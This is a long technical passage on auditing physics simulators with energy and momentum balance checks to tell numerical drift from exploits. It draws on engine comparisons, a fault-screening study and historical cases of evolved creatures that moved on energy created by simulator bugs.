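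When a trajectory has no record of forces, for instance because it came from a learned model, the engineer can compute them from the motion. MuJoCo's *inverse dynamics* function takes positions, velocities and accelerations and returns the force that must have acted in addition to contact and passive forces. Subtracting the known motor torques leaves an unexplained force, and the documentation suggests using its size to measure how badly the motion violates physics. For a walking robot, the most informative part is the unexplained force on the torso as a whole, because no motor acts on it directly. If the accelerations were computed from differences between successive velocities, the user must switch on the function's option for accelerations of that kind.

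This method is much weaker as an audit of MuJoCo itself. The inverse calculation uses the same contact model as the simulation, so it will account for a force from a faulty contact just as it would for one from a correct contact. An optional built-in comparison of the forward and inverse calculations can detect a solver that stopped too early, but it also can't detect an error in the contact model.

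### Forces that repair overlaps

The equation m(v′ − v) = hF holds for whatever total force the engine applied, so under this rule for work, the change in kinetic energy always equals the work of all the forces together. An engineer who counts every logged force as a known source will therefore find a residual of zero for any trajectory, even a physically impossible one. In the explicit Euler example, counting the spring's pull as an outside force gives R = 0 at every step, even though the energy grows 2.7-fold. The growth appears in R only if the engineer computes the spring's energy from its length, as ½kx², and leaves its pull out of the work.

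Gravity and springs have formulas for their energy, but contact forces usually don't. This matters because some contact forces have no physical counterpart. RSL, a robotics laboratory at ETH Zurich, describes one kind in the implementation notes to SimBenchmark, its comparison of five physics engines. Three of the engines (RaiSim, Bullet and ODE) have an *error reduction parameter*. When it is above zero, the engine adds a force that corrects position errors such as overlaps between bodies. The force reduces overlaps considerably, but the laboratory calls it artificial and notes that a system subject to it conserves neither energy nor momentum. The laboratory therefore set the parameter to zero in most of its tests.

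Correcting an overlap with the floor can add a lot of energy. Suppose a 10-kilogram robot has sunk 1 centimetre into the floor and the engine removes the whole overlap in one 5-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 2 metres per second. If the engine stores this as the robot's real velocity, the robot leaves the floor with 20 joules of kinetic energy, although lifting it out would have taken only about 1 joule. The residual will be about 21 joules if the engineer assumes that a fixed floor supplies no net energy, but almost zero if the engineer counts the floor's work as a known source.

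Setting the parameter to zero is less practical for an audit than for a benchmark, because the optimizer chose its trajectory with the correction on. Without the correction, feet may sink slowly into the floor, and the policy may fall whether or not it was exploiting anything.

In MuJoCo, the engineer can't subtract the repair force. The engine attaches a virtual spring and damper to each overlap, uses them to set a target acceleration, and solves for the contact force that best balances this target against the rest of the motion. This gives one number per constraint, which combines the force that holds the robot up with the force that undoes the overlap.

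Keeping a separate running total for each contact avoids this difficulty. The total starts at zero when a foot touches a fixed floor. It falls as the foot sinks in and may rise as the foot rebounds, but it should not end above zero, because the floor cannot return more energy than it received. In the sunken-robot example, the total is positive from the first step. The same rule works for joint limits. For two moving bodies, the engineer adds up the work on both. A moving belt can make the total positive, as in the earlier conveyor-belt example. MuJoCo's efc_vel then includes the belt's motion, so computing the work on the box requires the box's own velocity.

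Separate energy totals for the normal force and friction can reveal errors that a combined total can miss. In the earlier example of a sliding box that wrongly leaves the floor, the normal force adds exactly as much energy as friction removes, so the combined total stays at zero. The total for the normal force alone is positive, which is impossible for a box that was resting on a rigid floor. With MuJoCo's default setting, each logged contact force combines normal force and friction, so the engineer has to convert the forces before computing separate totals.

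Some engines repair overlaps by moving the bodies apart without applying a force. The resulting error doesn't show up in the contact total, but it appears in R as potential energy without a source. An audit therefore needs both R and the separate totals.

R alone can also miss an exploit because energy gains and losses can cancel. MuJoCo's documentation mentions a complicated pendulum that conserves energy well under the Runge–Kutta scheme, diverges under two other integrators and loses energy under a third. If an integrator removes 5 joules per second and a faulty contact creates 5 joules per second, R stays flat but the energy total for that contact climbs steadily.

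The entries for gravity compensation and damping also need checking. Gravity compensation cancels the weight of a body, so a simulated motor can raise a 5-kilogram arm by half a metre without supplying the required 24.5 joules. That energy is legitimate only if a counterweight, a spring or a motor on the real robot provides it. Damping should only remove energy, so its running total should never rise. But MuJoCo lets users define damping by a formula with several coefficients, and some choices of coefficients add energy. The software does not reject these choices, so a search that varies the coefficients could find them.

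### The checks in PhysCodeBench

A published benchmark uses simpler checks of the same kind. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCodeBench*, ask language models to write simulation programs from short descriptions, such as a cube sliding down a slope, and run the programs in the Genesis engine. Their checks read positions and velocities from the engine at every step, because a smooth video can hide a violated conservation law:

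- In a collision, the total momentum may change by at most 5% of its initial size.
- In free fall, the measured acceleration must be within 5% of g. On a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, it must be within 5% of g(sin θ − μ cos θ).
- An elastic collision must retain at least 95% of the kinetic energy. An inelastic one must lose an amount within a range specified for the scene.
- In scenes with soft bodies or fluids, the energy may only fall, speeds must stay bounded at the end, and bodies must not pass through one another.

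These checks contain no term for motor work, so they suit falling and colliding objects better than robots.

Many programs that ran without errors failed the checks. On 102 rigid-body and mechanics cases, programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had an average pass rate of 35%, compared with 81% for a system of specialized models that the researchers trained for the task. Both did worst on energy in elastic collisions, with 29% and 76%. These failures are ordinary programming mistakes, since no optimizer was searching for errors. In one faulty program, the coefficient of restitution, the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed, was 1.4, so a ball nearly doubles its energy at each bounce (1.4² = 1.96). Xie and colleagues report that expert-written programs passed 98.6% of separate tests tailored to each scene, but they leave these programs out of their breakdown of the conservation checks,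 so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

An engineer who uses these checks to look for exploits should change some of them. For example, the rule for elastic collisions sets no upper limit on the final kinetic energy. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, and the first bounces back at 0.5 metres per second while the second leaves at 2.5. Momentum is exactly conserved, but the kinetic energy rises from 2 joules to 3.25. This collision passes both checks, although it would fail one of the benchmark's tailored tests, which compares the final speeds with the exact solution.

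The momentum check has a different weakness. It divides by the initial momentum, which is zero when two equal balls meet head-on at the same speed, so the ratio is undefined. Dividing by the sum of the magnitudes of the two balls' momenta avoids the problem. The check also has to account for gravity if the balls collide in mid-air. Gravity changes the momentum of a ball moving at 2 metres per second by 5% in about 10 milliseconds, so a longer measurement would fail a perfect simulation unless the check subtracts gravity's impulse.

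In soft-body scenes, the energy total has to include the energy of stretched and compressed material. Otherwise a ball appears to gain energy from nothing when a trampoline throws it back into the air.

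## Telling an exploit from ordinary numerical error

An energy balance almost never closes exactly, even without an exploit. In the earlier spring example, semi-implicit Euler alone makes the energy swing by about 5%. Rounding and approximate contact forces also leave residuals. A residual is therefore evidence of an exploit only if it is larger than those the same simulator produces on ordinary motion. The size of those ordinary residuals is the simulator's *floor*. The *tolerance*, the largest residual a check accepts, must be above the floor.

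### Five engines compared in 2015

In 2015 Erez and colleagues measured drift in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX, using two systems with known conserved quantities. They develop MuJoCo, so they had an interest in the outcome. The first system, which they called the astronaut, is a humanoid simulated without gravity or a floor, so its momentum must stay constant whatever its motors do. Its energy must also stay constant once the motors, joint limits and collisions between its own limbs are turned off. The second system is the planar chain mentioned earlier. Its linear momentum can change because the hinge that holds it in place can exert a force on it.

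Drift shrinks with the time step h at a rate that depends on the *order* of the integration scheme. A scheme of order n accumulates error proportional to hⁿ, so halving the step halves the error of semi-implicit Euler, which has order one, and cuts the error of fourth-order Runge–Kutta by a factor of 16. MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta scheme did best in the energy tests by orders of magnitude, but Erez and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in systems with contact, where the contact solvers of all five engines rely on first-order steps. A walking robot can therefore have a much higher error floor than a floating one in the same engine.

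The engines' ranking also depended on which quantity was checked. ODE conserved the astronaut's angular momentum very well despite its first-order scheme, probably because it handles gyroscopic forces with special care. Engines that store each body's position separately best conserved linear momentum, which in those coordinates is a simple weighted sum of velocities. They were even more accurate with larger steps, presumably because fewer steps accumulate less rounding error. Linear momentum drifted more in MuJoCo, which stores joint angles and so has to compute it with a formula that changes with the robot's posture.

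Havok and PhysX, both built for games, ignored Coriolis forces. For a single spinning body, the missing term is the gyroscopic one, which makes an asymmetric object wobble as it flies. Without it, the object turns steadily about a fixed axis and its energy stays constant, so the error is visible in the angular momentum but not in the energy. If a body has twice the moment of inertia about one principal axis as about another, and spins equally fast about both, its angular momentum points 18 degrees away from its rotation axis. In the simulation, that direction rotates with the body, so the angular momentum vector changes by 63% of its magnitude in every half-turn, although it should stay constant when no torque acts.

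PhysX has changed since then. According to an undated reply to lowellm in *Physics simulator options*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the engine included Coriolis forces for jointed mechanisms but not yet for single bodies. NVIDIA's *PxRigidBodyFlag* reference page now lists a switch for gyroscopic forces on individual bodies, and NVIDIA's *Schema Configuration Classes* lists the same setting for Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework. An engineer still has to check that it is on. For Havok, Erez and colleagues cite only an engineer's suggestion for adding the forces by hand. Spinning an asymmetric body in an empty scene is a quick way to test whether any engine includes these forces.

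Most robots have no conserved quantity to test, so Erez and colleagues also compared each engine with itself. They ran a system at a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and took the result as the reference. They restarted the engine from ten points along this reference with a larger step, and measured how far the bodies were from the reference after a short interval. The interval has to be short because once two runs have separated, further differences may be physically correct.

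MuJoCo was the most consistent engine by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. In another test, a robot hand held a capsule while the arm swung. The hand kept its grip at time steps of up to 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Every engine passed at a small enough step, so the hand dropped the capsule at larger steps because of integration error.

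Re-running a simulation with a smaller time step reveals only errors caused by the step size. An engine that leaves out Coriolis forces converges, as the step shrinks, to a motion without Coriolis forces, so its results can agree across small step sizes and still be wrong.

### How contact and the integrator change the floor

Contact errors can add energy even when no optimizer is involved. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, rigid bodies collide elastically, so their total energy should stay constant, but it rose slowly because of errors in the contact impulses. Faster settings were less accurate. The test excluded MuJoCo because its soft contacts give no direct control over elasticity. A hopping robot's energy residual could therefore rise slightly without any exploit, and the rise would grow with the number of bounces.

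The results differ without contact. SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test* drops a four-legged robot through the air with its motors, damping and contacts off, and MuJoCo's Runge–Kutta scheme was again far more accurate than the first-order schemes. For the same robot, SimBenchmark ranks ODE first of five engines on momentum but fourth on energy. SimBenchmark's developers also wrote RaiSim, one of the engines compared. They tested old versions of the engines, so the rankings may no longer hold.

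Some integrators conserve momentum by construction. One kind, the *variational integrator*, applies the principle of least action directly to the sequence of time steps. Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) built a physics engine, Dojo, on this principle and compared it with MuJoCo on the astronaut, at time steps from 1 to 100 milliseconds. They drove the joints with random torques for one second, measured the momentum, and then followed the energy over 100 seconds. Dojo kept linear and angular momentum constant to machine precision, and its energy oscillated within narrow bounds that tightened as the time step shrank. MuJoCo's momentum and energy drifted in every case. So a momentum residual slightly above rounding error would be a warning sign in Dojo but ordinary in the version of MuJoCo they tested.

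Ordinary simulations can also violate state constraints by some baseline amount. Howell and colleagues dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat surface. In MuJoCo, its feet sank 28 millimetres into the surface at a step of 10 milliseconds and 46 millimetres at a step of 1 millisecond, while in Dojo they did not sink. MuJoCo's soft contact model permits such overlaps, so a smaller step did not remove them. An overlap check with a tolerance of 5 millimetres would have flagged this ordinary landing in MuJoCo.

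### Screening a simulator with known invariants

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured how often a check gives a false alarm, which none of these comparisons did. They put known faults into two simple simulators and looked for them with polynomial invariants.

The first simulator was Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, swinging freely with its motor off. Its observations are the cosines c₁, c₂ and sines s₁, s₂ of the joint angles and the two angular velocities ω₁, ω₂. Three invariants apply: c₁² + s₁² − 1 = 0, the same identity for the second joint, and conservation of the energy

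E = (7/4)ω₁² + ½c₂ω₁² + (5/4)ω₁ω₂ + ½c₂ω₁ω₂ + (5/8)ω₂² − 14.7c₁ − 4.9(c₁c₂ − s₁s₂).

The terms with velocities are the kinetic energy and the other terms are the potential energy. The second simulator was Reacher, a two-link arm that moves its fingertip towards a target. One of its five state constraints is that the fingertip's horizontal position equals ℓ₁c₁ + ℓ₂(c₁c₂ − s₁s₂) for link lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

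The screening has four steps:

1. *Compute a relative residual for each invariant.* For a state constraint this is the root-mean-square value of the polynomial divided by the typical combined size of its terms. For the energy, whose correct value differs from run to run, the standard deviation along each trajectory replaces the root-mean-square value.
2. *Do the same for a correct simulator.* Its residuals supply the floor.
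3. *Compare the two sets by rank.* The test sorts all the residuals together and computes how likely the suspect simulator's would be to rank so high by chance. With three invariants, each has to pass a threshold three times stricter, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at the intended 1%.
4. *Ignore anything below 10⁻⁸.* A rank test has no sense of scale. If one simulator's residuals are consistently larger in the seventeenth significant digit, the test reports a near-certain fault.

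One of the injected faults multiplied cos θ₁ by 1.02. The first identity then gives 0.0404 cos²θ₁ instead of zero. For angles spread evenly around the circle, the relative residual is about 0.012, a million times the cut-off in step 4.

The full list contained fifteen faults. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 or a gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8. Two changed the forces, by dropping a Coriolis term or adding a small constant torque. Two were numerical, with one using explicit Euler instead of Runge–Kutta and the other using a time step of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.005. The last four corrupted the observations, for example by swapping a sine with a cosine. Two correct simulators, started from new random seeds, served as controls.

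Without measurement noise, the screening detected all fifteen faults, identified exactly the invariants that each one broke, and produced no false alarms on the controls. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and compared the screening with generic statistical tests. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), Kolmogorov–Smirnov and a trained classifier test whether two collections of states come from the same distribution. A fourth test subtracts the two simulators' states step by step, which works only if both runs start from identical conditions.

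| Method | Faults found, independent runs, no noise | Faults found, identical starts, no noise | Faults found, identical starts, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 12 of 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Trained classifier | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Step-by-step difference | cannot run | 15 | 15 |
| Invariants, 32 blocks | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Invariants, whole trajectories | 15 | 15 | 12 |

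In the independent runs, the three distribution tests also raised a false alarm on the correct Acrobot, because a new seed produces different states. These tests cannot be used to detect exploits. A good gait visits states that random motion does not, so a distribution test would flag every optimized trajectory, whether or not it contained an exploit. An energy check avoids this problem because the energy of a correctly simulated pendulum stays constant wherever it swings.

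The step-by-step difference found every fault, even with noise. But it requires a second, correct simulator running from the same initial state, which an engineer auditing a finished simulator usually doesn't have. It also can't show which law was broken, because a wrong mass soon changes every coordinate. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the invariants' residuals instead of the raw states, it correctly located 14 of the 15 faults. The choice of what to measure therefore mattered more than the statistical test.

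Noise weakens the energy check more than it weakens checks on state constraints. With exact data, the screening found errors of 0.01% in every constant tested. With noise, the smallest detectable error was 0.1% in a Reacher link length but between 3% and 10% in Acrobot's constants. A state constraint compares each state with a known value, but the energy check tracks energy over time, so noise in the velocities looks like drift. A simulator's log has no measurement noise, but storing it at low precision has a similar, much smaller effect. Acrobot's observations are in single precision, which alone leaves a residual of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ in the identities. Reading the simulator's internal state avoids this rounding.

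The reference formulas do not have to be perfect. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael changed every coefficient by 0.1%, the screening still found 13 or 14 of the 15 faults, and with changes of 10% it found between 4 and 8. None of these changes caused a false alarm in 184 comparisons of correct simulators. An error in the formula inflates the residuals of both simulators alike, so it hides faults rather than causing false alarms. An energy audit is protected in the same way if it takes its floor from ordinary runs of similar motion.

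The conditions in this study were much easier than those in an exploit audit because neither simulator involved contact, most faults acted throughout the run, and no optimizer had chosen the motion. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that run on a floor, the search for polynomial invariants correctly found none. Checking such robots requires the balance laws from the previous section.

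When checking a balance law, the check's own arithmetic adds to the error floor. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael drove Acrobot with a constant torque of 1 newton-metre and computed the motor's power from the velocity at the start of each step. The average residual per step was about 0.0025 joules with a step of 0.05 seconds and 0.0001 joules with a step of 0.01 seconds. Averaging the power at the two ends of the step reduces this error from order h² to order h³, where h is the step size. In a damped, motor-driven Acrobot, a search of recorded data using averaged power clearly identified the balance law in 14 of 15 configurations, with damping coefficients correct to within 0.33%. With start-of-step power, the search clearly identified the law in only 2 configurations, and the damping was wrong by up to 96%.

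### Why energy is unusable on Acrobot as shipped

The Gymnasium software library sets Acrobot's time step to 0.2 seconds, long enough for a link turning at 5 radians per second to cover 57 degrees. With steps this coarse, even a fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme makes noticeable errors. The relative energy drift is 0.355% over 100 seconds of free swinging.

This sounds small, but many real faults disturb the energy less. A simulator with a wrong link length still conserves an energy of its own. The check uses the correct formula, so it registers only the difference between the two energies as the pendulum moves. An error of 1% in the first link's length changes the velocities by up to 1.6 radians per second, yet it disturbs the computed energy less than the integrator does. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael repeated the test at smaller steps over the same simulated time:

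| Time step | Relative energy drift | Smallest error located in a mass or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (as shipped) | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | none, even at 30% |
| 0.05 s | 4.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% or less |

Reducing the step to a quarter of its size cut the drift about 850-fold, which made even 0.1% errors, the smallest tested, clearly detectable. At the shipped step, a 30% error in the second link's mass raised the energy residual to 3.3 times its ordinary level, but with eight trajectories in each group this was not significant at the 1% level (p = 0.017).

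The size of the drift at one step can also be misleading. Gymnasium's alternative Acrobot equations, called "nips", omit a Coriolis term. In 40-second swings, the correct equations drift by 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the shipped step of 0.2 seconds and by 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.05 seconds. The drift of the faulty equations levels off near 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ however small the step. An engineer who looked only at the shipped step might take a drift of that size for ordinary integration error, since the correct equations drift more. At 0.05 seconds, the faulty equations drift about 250 times as much as the correct ones. The difference becomes obvious only when the engineer reduces the step and checks whether the drift falls as fast as the scheme's order predicts.

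### An audit of 350 release pairs

Injected faults are artificial, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also applied their method to published software. They compared 350 pairs of releases across eleven environments from the gym and Gymnasium libraries, some of which run on MuJoCo. They ran both releases in each pair with the same starting states and actions, so unchanged code should produce identical numbers.

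The comparison showed no change in the physics. All 275 pairs of classic control tasks, which include Acrobot, matched to the last bit. Among the 75 MuJoCo pairs, the non-chaotic environments agreed to within 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, a difference that recompiling the physics library can explain. The comparison would have caught a real change, because deliberately dropping Acrobot's Coriolis term or altering its mass produced differences of about 10.

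The audit did find an inconsistency in Reacher. The environment reads the joint angles after each step but takes the fingertip's position from an intermediate stage of the same step, a case of the mismatched fields described earlier. The equations that link the two have a residual of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which fell to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ when the position was recomputed before being read. The mismatch is too small to affect any training result and is below the screening's cut-off of 10⁻⁸. It stood out because other identities in the same observation held about nine orders of magnitude more precisely, and a single combined error score would have hidden it.

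A rounding error can grow until it looks like a large change in the physics. In InvertedDoublePendulum, a cart that balances two linked poles, the observations in each of thirteen pairs of releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, about one unit in the last digit. By the end of the run, they differed by between 0.045 and 10. The system is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. In one pair the gap grew tenfold every 32 steps, and at that rate a rounding error reaches a size of 1 in about 500 steps. The differences did not grow this way in Reacher, which was run on the same pairs of releases for just as long.

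Comparing two trajectories of a chaotic system is meaningful only over the first few steps, but a balance law can be checked over the whole trajectory. Even if two runs of the double pendulum end in completely different positions, the change in energy in each run still has to match the work done minus the energy lost.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should come from ordinary trajectories run in the same version of the engine, with the same integrator, time step and contact settings. If an engineer sets the tolerance at the largest residual among n ordinary trajectories, another ordinary trajectory of the same kind will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1), so 99 trajectories give a false-alarm rate of 1%. Auditing 20 designs at this rate gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance near 1% takes about 2,000 ordinary trajectories.

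The trajectories used to calibrate the tolerance must resemble the audited one in duration, speed and number of contacts. Drift builds up over time, the explicit Euler spring gained energy faster at higher frequencies, and the bouncing bodies gained energy with repeated impacts. A tolerance calibrated on slow walking would wrongly flag a legitimate sprint. But an engineer who calibrates on trajectories from late in the same optimization may include the exploit and set the tolerance too high to detect it. It is safer to use trajectories from hand-written controllers, policies from early in training, or motions that a real robot has already performed.

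The statistical unit should be the whole trajectory. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared correct simulators with one another 500 times in each of several settings, using a test designed to give false alarms 1% of the time. When they cut each Acrobot trajectory into four blocks and treated the blocks as independent, the false-alarm rate was 2.6% with noise. Without noise, it was 10.2% if they left out the cut-off at 10⁻⁸ and zero if they kept it. Blocks from one trajectory share a starting energy and a rate of drift, so four of them contain much less information than four separate runs. With one residual per trajectory, the highest false-alarm rate in any setting was 1.4%, which is consistent with 1%. Testing whole trajectories also detected slightly more faults under noise, as the first table shows.

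If the engineer records one number per trajectory, it can be the largest jump instead of an average, compared with the largest jumps in ordinary trajectories. A faulty contact that acts for a single step can disappear in the average of a ten-second run.

Energy gains and losses need separate tolerances. Since engineers rarely know friction and damping exactly, ordinary runs will show many harmless losses. Spurious gains have fewer harmless causes, and they can replace work the motors would have to do. Suppose the residuals of ordinary runs lie between −6% and +1% of the motors' work. If a 20-kilogram robot's motors supply 1,000 joules, a 6% tolerance in both directions would allow a spurious gain of 60 joules, enough to lift the robot 31 centimetres. A separate 1% limit on gains would allow only 10 joules, enough to lift it 5 centimetres. Losses still matter when the score rewards braking,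 as with the earlier robot on ice. Erez and colleagues report that game engines add artificial damping to keep simulations stable, and an optimizer could use this damping to stop a robot unrealistically fast.

Statistical significance is a poor measure of how much a violation matters. In the noise-free Acrobot tests, an error of 0.1% in gravity and an error of 30% in a mass gave the same p-value, the smallest the block test can produce, although their residuals were about 12 million and 2 billion times the ordinary level. An engineer should therefore compare the residual with the energy needed to achieve the score. For example, a 20-kilogram robot needs 196 joules to jump one metre. An unexplained gain of 2 joules cannot account for that jump, even if it is well above the ordinary level, but a gain of 100 joules could account for half of it.

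The engineer should rerun the chosen policy with a half or a quarter of the time step and the same number of actions per second. In a chaotic system the new run will soon diverge from the original, so the engineer should compare residuals and scores, rather than positions, over several starts. Alternatively, the engineer can start short runs from states along the original trajectory, as in the consistency test of Erez and colleagues, to see the effect of the time step before the paths separate.

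If the residual falls as fast as the scheme's order predicts when the time step shrinks, and the score stays the same, the residual was ordinary drift. If the score falls along with the residual, the design depended on integration error. A leg that keeps bouncing only because explicit Euler adds energy is an exploit of this kind, even though its residual shrinks just as harmless drift does. A lower score alone is weaker evidence, since a legitimate but delicate balancing policy may also fail when the step changes.

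A residual that does not shrink as the step gets smaller points to an error in the equations, such as the missing Coriolis term in the "nips" version of Acrobot, or to a flow that the engineer left out of the balance. Forces that repair overlaps can create more energy at a smaller step. In the earlier example of a robot sunk 1 centimetre into the floor, halving the step to 2.5 milliseconds doubles the speed of the repair and raises the robot's kinetic energy from 20 joules to 80. With a step of length h, an overlap caused by an impact at speed v is at most vh deep, so removing it in one step takes a speed of up to v. The spurious energy can then reach ½mv² at any step size.

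## Controllers that moved on energy the simulator created

Since the 1990s, researchers have described optimizers that exploited physics errors in simulators, but none of the accounts below reports a conservation check. People found most of these exploits by watching the motion, and a few because a score looked too good or the program crashed. The judgments below about which balance each exploit broke, and when a check would have detected it, are therefore inferences from descriptions of the motion and the simulator.

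### Swimmers that twitched

Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks to swim fast in a simulated fluid without gravity. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories that Sims co-authored, reports that his simulator first used a simple Euler method. This worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly and gained enough energy from these errors to swim at unrealistic speeds.

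Small parts make the error worse. In the earlier spring example, the exponent of the energy growth was proportional to the square of the oscillation frequency. Sims's joints had springs at their limits. Halving a part's size in every dimension reduces its moment of inertia to 1/32, so with the same spring the exponent is 32 times as large.

Fluid drag may also have added energy. If drag slows a part of mass m with a force c times its velocity v, explicit Euler gives the new velocity

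v′ = v(1 − hc/m).

When hc/m (time step times drag coefficient, divided by mass) is above 2, the part reverses direction and moves faster than before. Drag grows with surface area and mass with volume, so c/m is ten times as large for a part a tenth of the size. With a time step of 1/30 second, drag correctly slows a large flipper with c/m = 9 per second to 70% of its speed in one step. For a flipper a tenth of the size, hc/m is 3, so its speed doubles and its energy quadruples.

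In either case the energy balance fails, but the momentum balance can still hold because the logged fluid forces account for the swimmer's momentum. If drag was the source, a check on its running total would have failed at the first step where the total rose, since drag can only remove energy. If the joint springs were the source, the energy residual would have grown with each twitch, and within a few twitches it would have exceeded a tolerance calibrated on slow paddling.

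The system that Sims published in 1994 replaced the Euler method with an adaptive Runge–Kutta scheme, which estimates the error at each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. It typically took one to five steps per 1/30 second.

In 1999 and 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds (*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*). They selected creatures mainly for the distance they moved. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for that time step, and numerical errors grew until the body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey aborted the run if the engine gave too many warnings for a creature, or if they detected from signs such as very high velocities that the creature had already exploded.

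These stability checks catch explosions, but a creature that gains a few joules per stroke can stay below both thresholds for the whole run. An energy balance check would detect that gain, and would probably also have flagged the exploding creatures before their parts came loose. Taylor and Massey don't report that exploding creatures scored well, so the explosions may have been failures rather than exploits.

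### Pushing off from one's own body

Sims also evolved creatures to jump, and some exploited a bug in the collision code. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature that struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way shot into the air. It isn't clear from the published description what the code did wrong. It may have pushed one part without pushing the other equally in the opposite direction, in which case the creature's total momentum would have risen at the collision step with no outside force to explain it. Or it may have pushed both parts equally but much too hard, so that the lower one hit the floor and the floor pushed the creature into the air. The floor would then have supplied the momentum, and only the energy balance would have failed.

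The energy check flags both cases if the motors did less work than the jump required. A 10-kilogram creature needs 196 joules to rise 2 metres, and it leaves the ground with 63 newton-seconds of upward momentum. Gravity changes its momentum by only 3.3 newton-seconds in 1/30 second.

In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles reports a related case in which some of Sims's creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, thanks to a bug in how the simulator handled momentum. The evidence for this case is weaker because Hayles, a literary scholar, tells the story second-hand, and the Sims remark she quotes with it is a general warning about energy leaks that does not mention paddles. The story may be a version of the jumping bug.

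If the report is accurate, the exploit broke conservation of momentum in a way that no reasonable tolerance could excuse. Suppose the paddle, with mass m_a, and the trunk, with mass m_b, touch for one time step, and f is the contact force on the paddle. Then

m_a(v_a′ − v_a) = hf

m_b(v_b′ − v_b) = −hf.

Adding the two lines gives zero on the right, so the contact leaves the total momentum unchanged. This holds for any time step and any value of f, even if the contact solver got f badly wrong. The only ordinary numerical error is rounding, in about the sixteenth digit, which is far smaller than the momentum a creature would have to gain to travel by pushing on itself.

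Engines that store joint angles need a slightly looser tolerance, because their total momentum drifts slightly, as Erez and colleagues found. In these engines, the engineer can check each self-contact directly by adding its two logged forces, which should sum to zero at every step. The two forces should also act along the same line, since otherwise they turn the creature without any outside torque. For example, two opposite 100-newton forces along lines 1 centimetre apart give the creature a spurious torque of 1 newton-metre.

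An energy check could easily miss the paddling creature. Suppose a 1-kilogram paddle and a 9-kilogram trunk start at rest, and the motors swing them together at a relative speed of 2 metres per second. The paddle then moves at 1.8 metres per second and the trunk at 0.2 in the opposite direction, with a total kinetic energy of 1.8 joules. The impact should bring both to rest. If the code stops the trunk but applies only half of the opposing impulse to the paddle, 0.9 newton-seconds of momentum remain, and the creature drifts at 9 centimetres per second. A momentum check would fail at this first impact. Without drag, ten such strokes bring the creature to 0.9 metres per second. It then has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, but its motors have supplied at least 18, so the one-sided energy bound holds throughout.

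### Soft robots thrown up by the floor

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, or voxels, at the default resolution. Some voxels swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm, like muscles, and others were passive, either soft or stiff. Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten of these cycles.

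To save computing time, the simulator chose its time step according to the body. Lehman and colleagues, including Cheney, report that it treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Some robots then evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator had detected the contact, and the force that corrected the overlap pushed them out again. This added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

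The simulator's published design helps explain the bug. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes VoxCAD, the program that Cheney and colleagues used. VoxCAD uses the semi-implicit Euler scheme and treats the floor as a spring. Hiller and Lipson made the floor only as stiff as the voxel touching it, because a stiffer floor would have required a shorter time step, and they acknowledge that voxels can sink into it significantly.

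A spring floor can return more energy than it receives because the voxel's first step into the floor costs nothing. Before that step the voxel is above the floor, so no force slows it down, and after the step it may already be deep inside. Without damping or gravity, the ratio of the voxel's kinetic energy after the bounce to its kinetic energy before can reach at most

1 / (1 − (hω)²/4),

where ω is the frequency of the voxel on the floor spring. The result of each bounce depends on where the voxel happens to be when the step begins. With hω = 0.9, a voxel that starts the step exactly at the surface leaves with 23% more energy than it brought. One that starts half a step's travel above the surface sinks only half as far in that step and leaves with 11% less. Random bounces therefore include both gains and losses, but selection favours bodies whose rhythm produces the gains.

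This calculation also casts doubt on part of the story. Hiller and Lipson's rule keeps the time step below 1/(2πω) for the highest bond frequency in the body. For a voxel whose floor spring has that frequency, the largest possible energy gain is 0.6% per bounce, which light damping would remove. The rule also depends on the stiffest bonds and lightest voxels, not on the number of cells. Apparently, either Cheney's simulator used a different rule that allowed much longer steps, or the later account simplifies what happened.

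The exploit broke the energy balance, but the momentum balance would probably have closed, because the floor did push the robot up in the simulation. Computing R for the whole robot would require the work done by the swelling voxels, which can't be calculated from a log of their sizes alone. The running energy total for each floor contact doesn't require that work. On a fixed floor, this total should never be above zero when the contact ends, so the check would have fired at the end of the first bounce with a gain.

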